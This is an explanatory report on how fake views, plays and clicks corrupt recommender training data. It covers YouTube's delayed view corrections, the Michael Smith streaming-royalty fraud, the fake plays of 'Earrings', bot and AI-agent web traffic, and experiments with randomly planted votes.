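YouTube appears to remove views in daily batches. In most hours of the day, it removed an average of a few dozen views across the French channels, but it removed about 9,000 at four in the afternoon and more than 16,000 at five. Viewing peaked at different hours, from nine in the evening until two in the morning, and was lowest at about seven in the morning.

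Videos received most of their views on the day they came out, but YouTube made most removals on the second day. The number of separate interventions peaked on the second day and again on the sixth, which suggests a further round of checks. Only about 10% of corrections came before a video had reached 80% of its views, and 54% came after it had stopped gaining views.

These percentages cover only the first week. A video that seemed to have stopped gaining views after five days may have found viewers a month later, and the study missed any corrections made after that week. Kuchhal and Li (2022), in *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, tracked videos for longer and found that many corrections come later. They studied 123Movies, a free streaming site that made visitors sit through at least 30 seconds of a YouTube video before their film. The viewers were real people, but they hadn't asked for the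 video. Over nine months, Kuchhal and Li tracked the view counts of about 150,000 videos promoted this way. Most gained views at first and later lost a substantial number, some of them within a week. Kuchhal and Li presume that YouTube was removing the fake views, although they could not distinguish these from the videos' other views.

The French study may also exaggerate the delay. Removals are hardest to detect when a video is gaining views fastest, which for a news video is the first day. The 31% of removed views that the method misses may therefore include a disproportionate number that were removed early. Castaldo and colleagues repeated their analysis of daily rhythms and late corrections on the five-minute data and got similar results, which makes a large error less likely. But a very popular video can gain more views in five minutes than YouTube removes, so even the five-minute data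 could miss some early corrections.

Even a one-day delay in correcting view counts is long on YouTube. Castaldo and colleagues looked at the top 20 trending videos on seven different days and found that only a quarter had been up for more than a day. They also cite earlier research by Roth and others, which found that two-thirds of YouTube's suggestions stayed attached to a video for less than two days. Many videos could therefore enter and leave the trending and suggestion lists before the first large batch of corrections.

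### Popularity and late correction

Castaldo and colleagues suspect that fake views bring in real ones, and they offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that channels with more removed views also had more real views. As published, the formula is

c = 62.67 · v^1.0348

where c is the number of corrections and v the number of real views. This can't be right, because a channel with a million real views would have had about 100 million removed. The letters are the wrong way round. The study describes fake views as the variable that does the explaining and real views as the one it explains, so the formula should read

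v = 62.67 · c^1.0348

With 10,000 removed views, this gives about 860,000 real ones, which is believable. The 2022 version contains the same slip, with slightly different numbers.

Even when corrected, the formula is weak evidence that fake views attract real viewers. Its exponent is close to 1, so real and removed views grow almost in proportion, as they would under any fixed rate of removal. If YouTube rejected one view in a hundred at random on every channel, large channels would have more rejected views than small ones, even though none of those views had attracted anybody. Popular channels may also attract more bots, or more people who leave a video playing in several windows. Real and fake views could therefore be correlated even if YouTube's corrections were immediate and perfect, although Castaldo and colleagues argue that they should be independent in that case.

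The other evidence is that videos YouTube corrected mainly after the fourth day had on average three times as many views as those it corrected earlier, and almost four times as many as those it never corrected. This difference would make sense if fake views do more to promote a video the longer they stay up. But popularity could also cause the late correction, because a video that people are still watching on the fifth day can still collect fake views, which YouTube then removes on the sixth.

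The final version of the study acknowledges this problem. Settling it would require knowing when the fake views arrived, but YouTube reveals only the falling total. The fake views could have attracted real viewers only if they came first, and even that order would not prove that they did.

Researchers can sometimes get round this problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes the number of fake views but has no other connection with the number of real ones. Castaldo and colleagues could not find one. Likes, comments and subscriptions were unsuitable because they all rise with real views, and the type of channel was little help because YouTube had corrected view counts on almost every channel. Researchers can get a clearer answer from experiments in which they add fake votes themselves, at random.

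### What a late correction leaves in the recommender

Suppose a video gets 1,000 real views and 500 fake ones on its first day. If nobody filters the log, that night's training treats all 1,500 as evidence of what people want. The next day, the recommender shows the video more widely and brings it 300 real viewers who would not otherwise have seen it. Later that day, YouTube removes the 500 fake views. Leaving aside any other viewers, the counter now shows 1,300 views, all of them real.

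The public count now includes only real views, but 300 of them happened because of the 500 fake views that came first. Those 300 are also in the log, and the next round of training will use them. A search for fake views would not find them, since real people watched the video and may have enjoyed it. To undo the whole effect, YouTube would have to work out who would have seen the video without the fake views.

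The numbers are invented, and the real effect may often be smaller. When a recommender shows a dull video to more people, many of them skip it, and the log records those skips. A model that predicts satisfaction, like the one Liu and colleagues describe, should then lower its estimate for the video. Fake views would therefore give a dull video only a brief advantage, and would do more for a video that real viewers like once they see it. Even a brief advantage may be enough for a news video, because most of its audience comes on the first day.

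YouTube could wait for the corrections before it trains on a day's views. Waiting for the second-day batch would delay training by a day, and waiting for the sixth-day checks would make the model nearly useless for news. Castaldo and colleagues suggest slowing the recommender to match the checks, and hiding or reducing the displayed count for the first few hours. The second idea resembles the old pause at 301. It would keep people from being impressed by a false count, but would not affect a model trained directly on the log.

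It would be better to train only on views that have already passed the immediate check. Since at least 2015, YouTube has separated views it trusts from views it is still reviewing, so it may well do this already. Outsiders cannot see whether it does, or whether views removed from the counter are also removed from the training data. On its help page for invalid traffic, YouTube tells creators that it still recommends their videos when it has limited their advertising, but not what it does with the fake views.

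Outsiders often can't explain a change in the public view counts. From about 10 August 2025, views from desktop computers dropped on many technology channels. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) describes how two well-known YouTubers argued over the cause. One attributed the drop to the season and to channels losing their appeal, while the other pointed out that many channels had seen it at the same time. Castaldo and colleagues want YouTube to publish the number of views it removes from each video. That would settle some of these arguments, and researchers would no longer have to record the counts every hour, but they would still need separate information about the training data.

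## Fake plays in music streaming: the Smith fraud and the song "Earrings"

Music streaming services use plays to divide money as well as to rank songs. A typical service sets aside a share of its revenue as a royalty pool and pays it out in proportion to plays. Suppose the pool holds $1 million and users play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. Someone who adds 2 million fake plays will collect about $9,900, and each genuine play will earn about 1% less. A musician with 100,000 genuine plays will get $495 instead of $500.

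Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took money from streaming royalty pools for about seven years by spreading fake plays across a very large catalogue of songs. In June 2026, fake plays pushed a single song, Malcolm Todd's "Earrings", to the top of Spotify's US chart, apparently to win a bet.

### Smith's catalogue

The fullest account of the fraud is the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one of its three charges, so some of the details remain allegations. According to the indictment, he registered thousands of accounts under false names on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. He mostly used family plans, which cost less per user, and ran software that made the accounts play songs he owned.

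In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the accounts could earn:

52 cloud computing accounts × 20 streaming accounts on each = 1,040 streaming accounts

1,040 accounts × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

That comes to about $1.2 million a year. Each account would have had to start a new song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night.

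Smith owned too few songs to keep the number of fake plays on each one low. If he had owned 100 songs, for example, each would have received about 6,600 fake plays a day. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' tracks to streaming services, warned him that one song fitted the usual pattern of abuse. That October the distributor planned to withdraw all his releases after complaints from several services. By May 2019 he understood the problem and wrote to a co-conspirator, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

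Smith used AI-generated songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed the following February to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. The company would get 15% of the streaming revenue or $2,000 a month, whichever was more. Smith gave the files randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artist names, such as "Calm Knuckles".

Prosecutors put the catalogue at hundreds of thousands of songs. If there were 200,000, the plays in the 2017 email would amount to about three a day for each song. The email is a year older than the AI songs, however, and later figures are higher:

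| Basis | Fake plays a day | Plays a day per song, if there were 200,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's email of October 2017 | 661,440 | 3 |
| His claim of 4 billion plays from 2019 to February 2024 | about 2.15 million | 11 |
| YouTube Music family plans alone, April 2023 | about 2.7 million | 13 |

Even 13 plays a day would not look odd for an obscure song. But the prosecutors exaggerated how thinly the plays were spread. They wrote that a billion plays divided among tens of thousands of songs would leave each with only "a couple" of plays. Divided among 50,000 songs, a billion plays is 20,000 each. Smith's songs could collect large totals without looking odd as long as the plays came slowly.

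The last row of the table comes from prosecutors' comparison of Smith with Taylor Swift. According to NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs* (2026), Smith's accounts played his songs 80.9 million times that month on YouTube Music family plans, while Swift's whole catalogue received 9.3 million plays on the same plans. The figures exclude plays outside family plans, so they don't show that Smith had more plays than Swift on YouTube Music as a whole.

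The fraud was profitable because a streaming subscription has a fixed price, no matter how much the subscriber listens. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* points out that on many services a fraudster can collect more in royalties than the subscriptions cost, until someone notices. Smith claimed $12 million in royalties for his 4 billion plays, or 0.3 cents each. At that rate, an account playing 636 songs a day would earn about $57 a month. He put $1.3 million onto debit cards for the accounts between about 2020 and 2023.

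The indictment put Smith's fraudulent royalties at more than $10 million. By the time he was sentenced, prosecutors believed he had earned over $14 million in total, of which more than $8 million was fraudulent, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026). He has to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months and the probation office had suggested 24, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. His lawyers wanted probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group,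 replied in a letter to the court that every fake play had reduced the value of every legitimate one.

Both arguments fit the example of the $1 million pool, in which the musician loses $5 and the fraudster gains $9,900. A loss that small gives nobody a reason to complain, and a musician couldn't detect it anyway, because the value of a play changes each month with the service's revenue and total plays. So the services and the organisations that distribute the money have to find this kind of fraud themselves.

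Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, describes the case as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Denmark had earlier convicted a man who used bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, and an appeal court raised his sentence from 18 months to 24 in February 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*).

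### One day at number one

"Earrings" first appeared on a 2024 mixtape and became popular again through TikTok. It had been in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart for weeks when its plays rose by nearly 70% between 28 and 29 June 2026, which took it from fourth place to first. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 plays, and the song dropped back to fourth.

If the removed plays accounted for the whole rise, the song went from roughly 710,000 plays a day to 1.2 million. The song's return to its old position suggests that they accounted for most of the rise. The difference of about half a million plays is less than Smith expected from his 1,040 accounts in a day in 2017, so an operation of that size could have produced enough plays to top the chart.

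Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet on future events, offered a contract on which song Spotify's US users would play most in June, and it attracted about $3 million in trades. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that a week before the jump, traders had given "Earrings" about a 2.5% chance. At that price, a winning bet would pay about 40 times the stake, although The Next Web puts the return at 20 times. By contrast, 500,000 plays would earn at most about $2,500 in royalties at Smith's rates.

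One day's plays seem unlikely to decide a contract on a whole month. At 710,000 plays a day, "Earrings" would have had about 21 million in June, so the fake plays would have added little more than 2%. They could have changed the winner only if the leading songs were very close.

Spotify confirmed less than many headlines implied. The company said that all streaming services face manipulation and that it doesn't pay royalties on manipulated plays, according to a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026). The figure of 500,000 came from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. The Next Web adds that Spotify investigated and blamed bots for a large share of the disputed plays, but gives no source.

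The suspicion about Kalshi began with Caleb Davies, a trader who studies Spotify's figures to bet on its charts. He calculated that the jump was 11.24 standard deviations from normal and had a one in 77 octillion chance of happening randomly. Those odds are correct only if daily changes follow a normal distribution, in which very large changes almost never occur. But a song's plays can jump for real reasons, such as a viral video that uses it. Davies's calculation shows that the rise was far outside the song's usual range, which gave Spotify good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the plays came from bots or a sudden crowd of real listeners.

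It also doesn't show who was responsible. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) blames Kalshi users in its title as if this were settled, but its evidence is the timing and the motive. None of these reports suggests that Todd was involved, and The Fader writes that his label also appears uninvolved. Kalshi said in early July that it was investigating.

Kalshi had paid out on the contract before Spotify corrected the play count. The correction took a few days at most, faster than many of YouTube's, but it could not reverse the bets. A source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add checks before it publishes its charts.

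More bets of this kind are likely to tempt people to fake plays. A co-founder of Kalshi told Billboard in late April that trading on its music contracts had already passed $400 million in 2026. Traders also have a reason to look for fakes, as Davies did, because a manipulated chart can cost them money.

### How each scheme corrupts the data

The fake plays of "Earrings" raised its play count sharply but briefly. How much they would mislead a recommender depends on the period over which it measures plays. The increase would be 70% for a system that promotes songs whose plays have just risen, but about 2% for one that averages over a month, because the song had so many genuine plays. The main risk is that the brief rise has lasting effects, for example if real listeners try the song because it is at number one.

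Smith's fake plays hardly changed the rank of any song, but they made up nearly all the listening data for his own songs, so a recommender would have learned who likes "Zygotic Washstands" from bots.

Smith's accounts could also have created false links between songs in any recommender that relates songs by their shared listeners. Suppose ten of his bot accounts play two of his songs and nobody else plays either. The songs look like a perfect match because they share all their listeners. Two real hits with a million listeners each might share 100,000 of them, or 10%, so by this measure the link between Smith's songs is ten times as strong. Recommenders can reduce this problem by giving less weight to links that rest on few accounts, but this would have been less effective against Smith because he had thousands of accounts.

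These links may not have affected many real listeners. Prosecutors say the accounts were programmed to play Smith's own music. If so, most of the false links would have joined his songs to each other. Someone who came across one of his songs might have been recommended more of them, but a fan of a real artist would have been unlikely to see any. Bots that also played popular songs would do more harm, because they would link the fake songs to music that people already listen to. The court documents are about royalties and give no evidence about Smith's effect on recommendations.

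### Which checks work

A service could have detected the jump in "Earrings" by comparing each song's plays with its recent history, which is how Davies found it using public data. This check will also flag songs that have suddenly become popular with real listeners, so the service then has to look at who played them. Half a million plays would be suspicious if they came from new accounts that play little else, but probably genuine if they came from long-standing users with varied tastes. Only the service can see who played a song, which is one reason for it to check before publishing a chart rather than rely on outsiders to complain afterwards.

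The same check would have missed Smith's AI songs, since a song that goes from zero to 13 plays a day is unremarkable. His activity becomes obvious only when someone groups the plays by account or by who earned money from them. An account that plays 636 songs every day is playing music around the clock. All the plays also earned money for Smith, who in April 2023 was receiving about 2.7 million plays a day from a single type of subscription on a single service. Grouping the plays by artist would have failed because he had invented so many artists. The service would have had to group them by the person it was paying, whose name may appear only in a distributor's records.

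The size of Smith's catalogue also raised suspicion at the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects some of the royalties US streaming services owe to songwriters. The MLC questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly, and halted his payments in March and April 2023. His representatives replied that he had written all the music himself. The MLC was well placed to notice him because it receives data from many services, while each service sees only its own plays. It says it identified the fraud early, but Smith had been playing the AI songs for more than four years by the time it stopped paying him.

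Smith's case also shows that a check can make fraud harder to find. When the distributor and the services acted against songs with too many plays, he got more songs to spread the plays across. A limit on the plays that one owner can be paid for would give the next fraudster a reason to invent more owners. Inventing owners is harder than inventing artists if distributors verify their customers' identities, but Smith had already used dozens of fake names to get his debit cards.

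### Estimates of scale

*How AI-generated music is emerging as a threat to streaming royalties* (Singh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that industry executives estimate nearly 10% of music streams are now fraudulent. The executives have an interest in a high figure, because the industry is asking for tougher action and money that services keep from fraudsters goes to labels and other rights holders. Singh gives no method for the estimate, so it is best read as an informed opinion.

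Deezer, a French streaming service, found in its own data that as many as 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. This estimate depends on how well Deezer identifies both AI-generated tracks and fake plays, and the company benefits from appearing vigilant about both.

The figure also covers only AI-generated tracks, so it can't be compared directly with the 10%. If such tracks received 1% of all plays, fake plays of them would be at most 0.85% of the total. If Deezer's rate applied on other services, AI-generated tracks would need about 6% of all plays there to account for even half of the executives' 10%. The remaining fake plays would be of music made by people.

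### Penalties and the Copyright Office inquiry

Services and distributors can withhold royalties, remove tracks or close accounts. Federal rules also make manipulated plays ineligible for the royalties the MLC distributes. Withholding royalties works against someone like Smith, who needed them, but it would not deter a person who expects to be paid by a prediction market.

Removing tracks or banning their owner has a different weakness, because the owner can switch distributors. Smith's first distributor moved to withdraw his music in 2018, but by March 2019 he was working with another. In March 2023 he promised yet another distributor not to engage in fraudulent streaming. The Streaming Integrity Initiative, which the recording industry's global body IFPI supports, tries to address this problem. More than a dozen labels and distributors joined it in September 2026. Its guidelines say distributors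 should verify their customers' identities, act against repeat offenders and share information about fraud.

A penalty can also harm the wrong person. If Spotify had removed "Earrings", it would have punished Todd for plays he apparently had nothing to do with. Spotify avoided this by subtracting the plays and leaving the song up. Removal makes more sense when nearly all of a catalogue's plays are fake. In 2023 Spotify took down tracks uploaded through Boomy, an AI music app, after detecting artificial streaming.

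Spotify has also announced plans to start labelling some profiles as "AI Persona" in September 2026 if the artist's identity appears to be AI-generated. According to Singh, Spotify will generally not recommend music from these profiles to users who don't already follow them. This could protect listeners even when Spotify misses the fake plays. But the rule depends on how the artist is presented, so it would have made no difference to "Earrings", and it will also exclude AI musicians whose listeners are real.

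Artists have had little success suing streaming services over fake plays. Music Business Worldwide mentions a proposed class action that accused Spotify of letting billions of fake plays inflate the play counts of Drake and other artists. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2026.

Congress may still change the rules. On 7 October 2026, the day after Smith was sentenced, the US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud. *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* (Houghton, 2026) calls the Smith case the catalyst, but the request from Congress came earlier. The Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* lists a letter from Representative Fitzgerald dated 21 May.

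The office wants evidence on how common the fraud is, what contributes to it, how it relates to AI-generated music, how well current defences work, and whether new laws or voluntary measures would help. Comments are due by 23 November and replies by 21 December. Much of the evidence will have to come from labels, distributors and streaming services, because they hold the data. The inquiry would be most useful if they also explained how they decide that a play is fake and what share of all plays they checked.

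## Clicks from crawlers and AI agents

Michael Smith needed streaming services to count what his bots played, but most programs that open web pages have some other purpose, and their owners don't care what the site counts. Search engines send crawlers to copy pages for their indexes, shops run scrapers to check competitors' prices, and site owners run scripts that load a page every few minutes to check that it still works. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) also mentions browser add-ins that load linked pages in advance. More recently, AI agents have begun to browse and shop for users.

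These programs follow fixed patterns, so the errors they cause don't cancel out as random errors tend to. Suppose a shop sells a popular lamp that 10,000 people view in a month and an obscure one that 100 people view. One viewer in 20 buys, so the popular lamp has 500 sales and the obscure one has 5. A competitor's scraper then opens every page three times a day, which adds 90 views to each lamp over a month. The popular lamp's sales per view barely change, from 5% to 4.96%, but the obscure lamp's fall to 2.6%. A system that ranks products by sales per view would place the obscure lamp too low, while one that ranks by views would place it too high. Another year of data wouldn't help, because the scraper would keep adding views at the same rate.

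This problem is easier than fraud in one respect, because the scraper's owner has nothing to gain from either ranking. The owner therefore has no reason to evade a filter that only leaves the scraper's visits out of the shop's data. Blocking the scraper, however, would give the owner a reason to disguise it.

### How sites filter their logs

Many crawlers identify themselves through the user agent, a short text in each web request that names the browser or program making the request. A site can drop every request whose user agent is on a list of known crawlers, but this misses any program that gives the name of an ordinary browser.

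Advertisers don't want to pay for views by machines, so the advertising industry has detailed rules for detecting them. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for audience measurement, divides invalid traffic into two categories in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). General invalid traffic is what routine checks can catch, such as listed crawlers, visits from data centres known to be a source of invalid traffic, and pages that a browser loaded in advance but nobody opened. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis to find, and includes hijacked devices, click farms and bots that pass for people.

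The Media Rating Council categorises invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect, regardless of intent, so it puts automated monitoring and testing in the same category as click farms. In *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the council explains that it avoids the word "fraud" because intent can't always be determined. Disregarding intent also suits training data, since a crawler's view is not evidence of preference, whatever the reason for it. But traffic that is valid for advertising can also be poor evidence of preference. The council's 2020 standard accepts openly disclosed reward programmes, although someone who clicks to earn points may have no interest in the item.

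Companies that the council accredits must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts advertisers pay for. The council only encourages them to look for sophisticated invalid traffic, and those that do often remove it later, partly so that bot operators can't work out how they were detected. As with YouTube's late corrections, a recommender may already have trained on the visits by then. Google tells advertisers that it is unlikely to catch all invalid traffic, and Microsoft's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* contains a similar admission about clicks.

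### Bots in Microsoft's experiments

Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker worked at Microsoft on A/B tests, in which a site shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. In 2010 they reported that robots commonly made 15% to 30% of page views at a large search engine or portal. One robot, which identified itself as Internet Explorer 8, clicked 600,000 times in a month.

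Suppose each group in a test contains 100,000 people who click ten times a month on average. If that robot is assigned to one group, the group's average rises from 10 to 16, even if the two versions are equally good. A standard significance test probably wouldn't count this difference as significant, because a single visitor accounts for all of it. But the robot adds so much noise that the test could miss a real 5% improvement.

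The share of users who clicked at least once would hardly change, since the robot counts as one user among 100,000. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend checking such measures alongside the ones a business cares about. They also suggest removing visitors who search implausibly often or fast, or who search a lot and never click.

The number of robots in a log also depends on how the site records clicks. In one Microsoft experiment, the old version of a page recorded ad clicks by redirecting the visitor, and the new version used JavaScript, code that runs in the browser. Some robots ignore JavaScript, and the two methods also lost different numbers of clicks, so the comparison was significantly biased.

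Microsoft researchers later gave higher figures for Bing. Dmitriev's slides, *A/B Testing at Scale* (2016), put bots at over 50% of its traffic. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), as quoted on Goodreads, gives over 50% for the United States and over 90% for China and Russia. Neither passage defines "traffic", so the figures don't show that bots' share had grown since 2010, and they are too old to describe Bing today.

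### Shares of web traffic in 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites. Its *2025 Year in Review* sorted requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure, by who or what made them. Over the year, people made 43.5% of these requests, non-AI bots 47.9%, Google's crawler 4.5% and AI bots 4.2%, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%*. Cloudflare counted Google's crawler separately because it collects pages for both search and AI training. On 2 December, people made 47% of requests and non-AI bots 44%, according to Search Engine Journal.

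FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* quotes Cloudflare as saying that about 30% of web traffic comes from bots. Their share of HTML requests can be higher, because a person's browser also fetches the images, scripts and other files on a page, while a simple crawler may take only the HTML. If 100 people and 100 crawlers each open a page, the crawlers make half of the HTML requests. If each person's browser also fetches 20 other files, the crawlers make only 100 of the 2,200 total requests, or less than 5%.

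Mixing bots' share of HTML requests with their share of all traffic can produce impossible results. Lagonsin (2026), in *US accounts for 53.5% of global bot traffic, says Decodo*, reports an analysis by Decodo, a company that sells proxy servers, which found that bots make 57.4% of web requests worldwide and that 53.5% of bot traffic comes from the United States. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* adds that bots make up 43.6% of US traffic. If these figures all counted the same kind of traffic, American bots would make 30.7% of the world's requests, and the United States would make 70%. Adding the next eight countries, calculated the same way, brings the total to 128%. The total would be 67%, which is possible, if bots made 30% of traffic, so Decodo may have combined a worldwide share of HTML requests with country figures for all traffic.

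Bot traffic varies widely by country because bots run where data centres are. Decodo puts it at 71.1% of all traffic in Ireland but 14.9% in India. A public website that learned regional tastes from unfiltered views would therefore learn Ireland's less accurately than India's.

None of these figures measures the share of bots in a recommender's training data. A platform that trains only on the activity of logged-in users should record far fewer crawlers than a public website does.

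### An agent with a person behind it

According to Cloudflare, "user action" crawling, in which an AI system opens a page to fulfil a user's request, grew more than fifteenfold in 2025.

The advertising industry has not settled how to count visits by AI agents. Digiday reported that an advertiser stopped all its spending at Salon, an online magazine, after a spike in these visits set off a warning about invalid traffic. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" AI agents as a grey area. The council expects to finish its new AI standards in phases by early 2027.

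An advertiser needs to know whether a visit is worth paying for, while the operator of a recommender needs to know whose preference it shows. Suppose someone asks an agent for a blue stapler under $15, and the agent opens ten product pages and buys one of the products. The request shows what the user wanted, but the user didn't choose the ten pages and may never have seen the nine products the agent rejected.

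Even an agent's purchases partly reflect the agent rather than the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed two rows of four products. They asked agents to choose something suitable for a typical person, with no particular requirements. For each of eight product categories, they made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. This let them separate the effect of each feature from the appeal of the product itself.

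To measure the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score V, which adds up terms for its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + … + exp(V₈)]

If the eight products were identical and position made no difference, each would have a 12.5% chance. The table shows the chances for identical products, in percent, calculated from the published estimates.

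| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5 | 37.4 | 13.1 |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 14.3 |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 12.1 |

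GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product three times as often as an identical product beside it, while Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one beside it more than twice as often as the top-left one. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Strong position effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the advantage moved from products in the bottom row to those in the top row.

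The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents are more biased than people, who also favour prominent positions. Still, a platform can't rely on position corrections estimated from human clicks for agents. It needs a separate correction for each model, and a model update can suddenly make that correction wrong.

An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

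To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the category and model combinations. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. A recommender trained on those sales would register a rise in people's preference for the cover, although only its description had changed.

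The agents were much more reliable when the user had asked for something specific. The newest models tested made almost no mistakes in choosing a product by budget, colour or brand. But when the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, and the user had not mentioned ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Newer models may do better. The mock shop had no product pages to browse, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the clicks an agent makes before its final choice.

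### What could serve as a preference label

The best evidence of a user's preferences in an agent's record is what the user asked for. If a platform receives the preferences the user stated, such as "blue" or "under $15", it can treat them as explicit feedback.

A purchase is a reasonable positive label for the product, especially if the user approved it before payment and didn't return it. But it isn't evidence that the user preferred the product to the others on the page, because the user may not have compared them. If the agent shows the user three staplers and the user picks one, the platform gets two genuine preference pairs, one for each stapler the user turned down. The platform should not create pairs from staplers that only the agent saw.

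An agent's clicks, page views and unopened pages shouldn't count as evidence of what its user likes or dislikes. The time an agent spends on a page may depend mainly on how fast the software runs. These records can still help engineers predict what agents will do.

To tell these kinds of evidence apart, a platform would have to log:

- whether an agent was acting, and which model and version it used
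- the requirements the user gave
- the products the agent saw, with their order, descriptions and badges
- the options the user saw, and whether the user or the agent made the final choice
- whether the user later returned the product.

Engineers could correct for position if the platform recorded which model each agent runs and the order in which products appeared. If agents running GPT-4.1 buy the top-left product three times as often as its neighbour, position alone would explain the difference. The same sales through Claude Sonnet 4 would be strong evidence in favour of the top-left product, because it sold more despite being in a worse position for that model. The platform could keep these corrections up to date by shuffling the results in a small share of agents' visits.

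Much of this information belongs to the company that runs the agent, and a user may not want a shop to read the whole request. The agent could pass on only the requirements that matter for the search. Agent companies also have little reason to declare their agents' visits if sites then treat those visits as invalid.

A declaration wouldn't prove much by itself, since someone running fake accounts could claim that every bot was shopping for a real customer. Purchases are harder to fake than clicks because they cost money, but a seller who buys their own product gets most of it back.

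## Whether fake votes attract real ones

Castaldo and colleagues could not tell whether fake views on YouTube had attracted real ones, which would remain after any correction to the view count. Other researchers have tested the effect directly by adding votes at random and observing the results.

Fake engagement could attract real engagement in two ways. People may think better of an item, or become curious about it, when it looks popular. Ranking systems may also show the item to more people, some of whom will click on it even if they never see a count. A site that displays likes but sorts posts by date has only the first effect, while one that hides likes but ranks by them has only the second.

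### One random vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. According to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, 4,049 comments got one up-vote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got one down-vote, and the rest got no added vote. Users could not tell that researchers had cast these votes. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

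When the researchers had already up-voted a comment, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. For example, if 3 viewers in 100 would otherwise have up-voted it, about 4 would do so after the planted vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. The 25% apparently excludes the planted vote, since MIT News describes it as a higher rating from other users.

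People rated the comments 308,515 times, or about three times per comment if that total covers every comment. One planted vote was therefore a large share of a comment's votes, and it would probably matter much less on a post with thousands. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when someone buys hundreds of votes at once. But a single vote is cheap, at about seven cents for the Reddit upvotes that Héder recorded.

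The planted down-votes made little difference to the final ratings. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the down-vote while others corrected it with an up-vote, and the two cancelled out. This may not happen everywhere, because users of this site tended to up-vote anyway. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), however, tested random votes on Reddit and found that down-votes lowered the final scores of both posts and comments, while up-votes raised the scores of posts but not of comments.

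Users can also correct only the fake engagement they can see. If a fake account tells X that it is "not interested" in a post, other users don't know about it and can't counter it.

Positive herding appeared in some subjects, such as politics and business, but not in others, such as economics and IT. The 4,049 up-voted comments were spread over at least seven subjects, so some subjects may have had too few comments to show an effect.

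### Popularity in a music market

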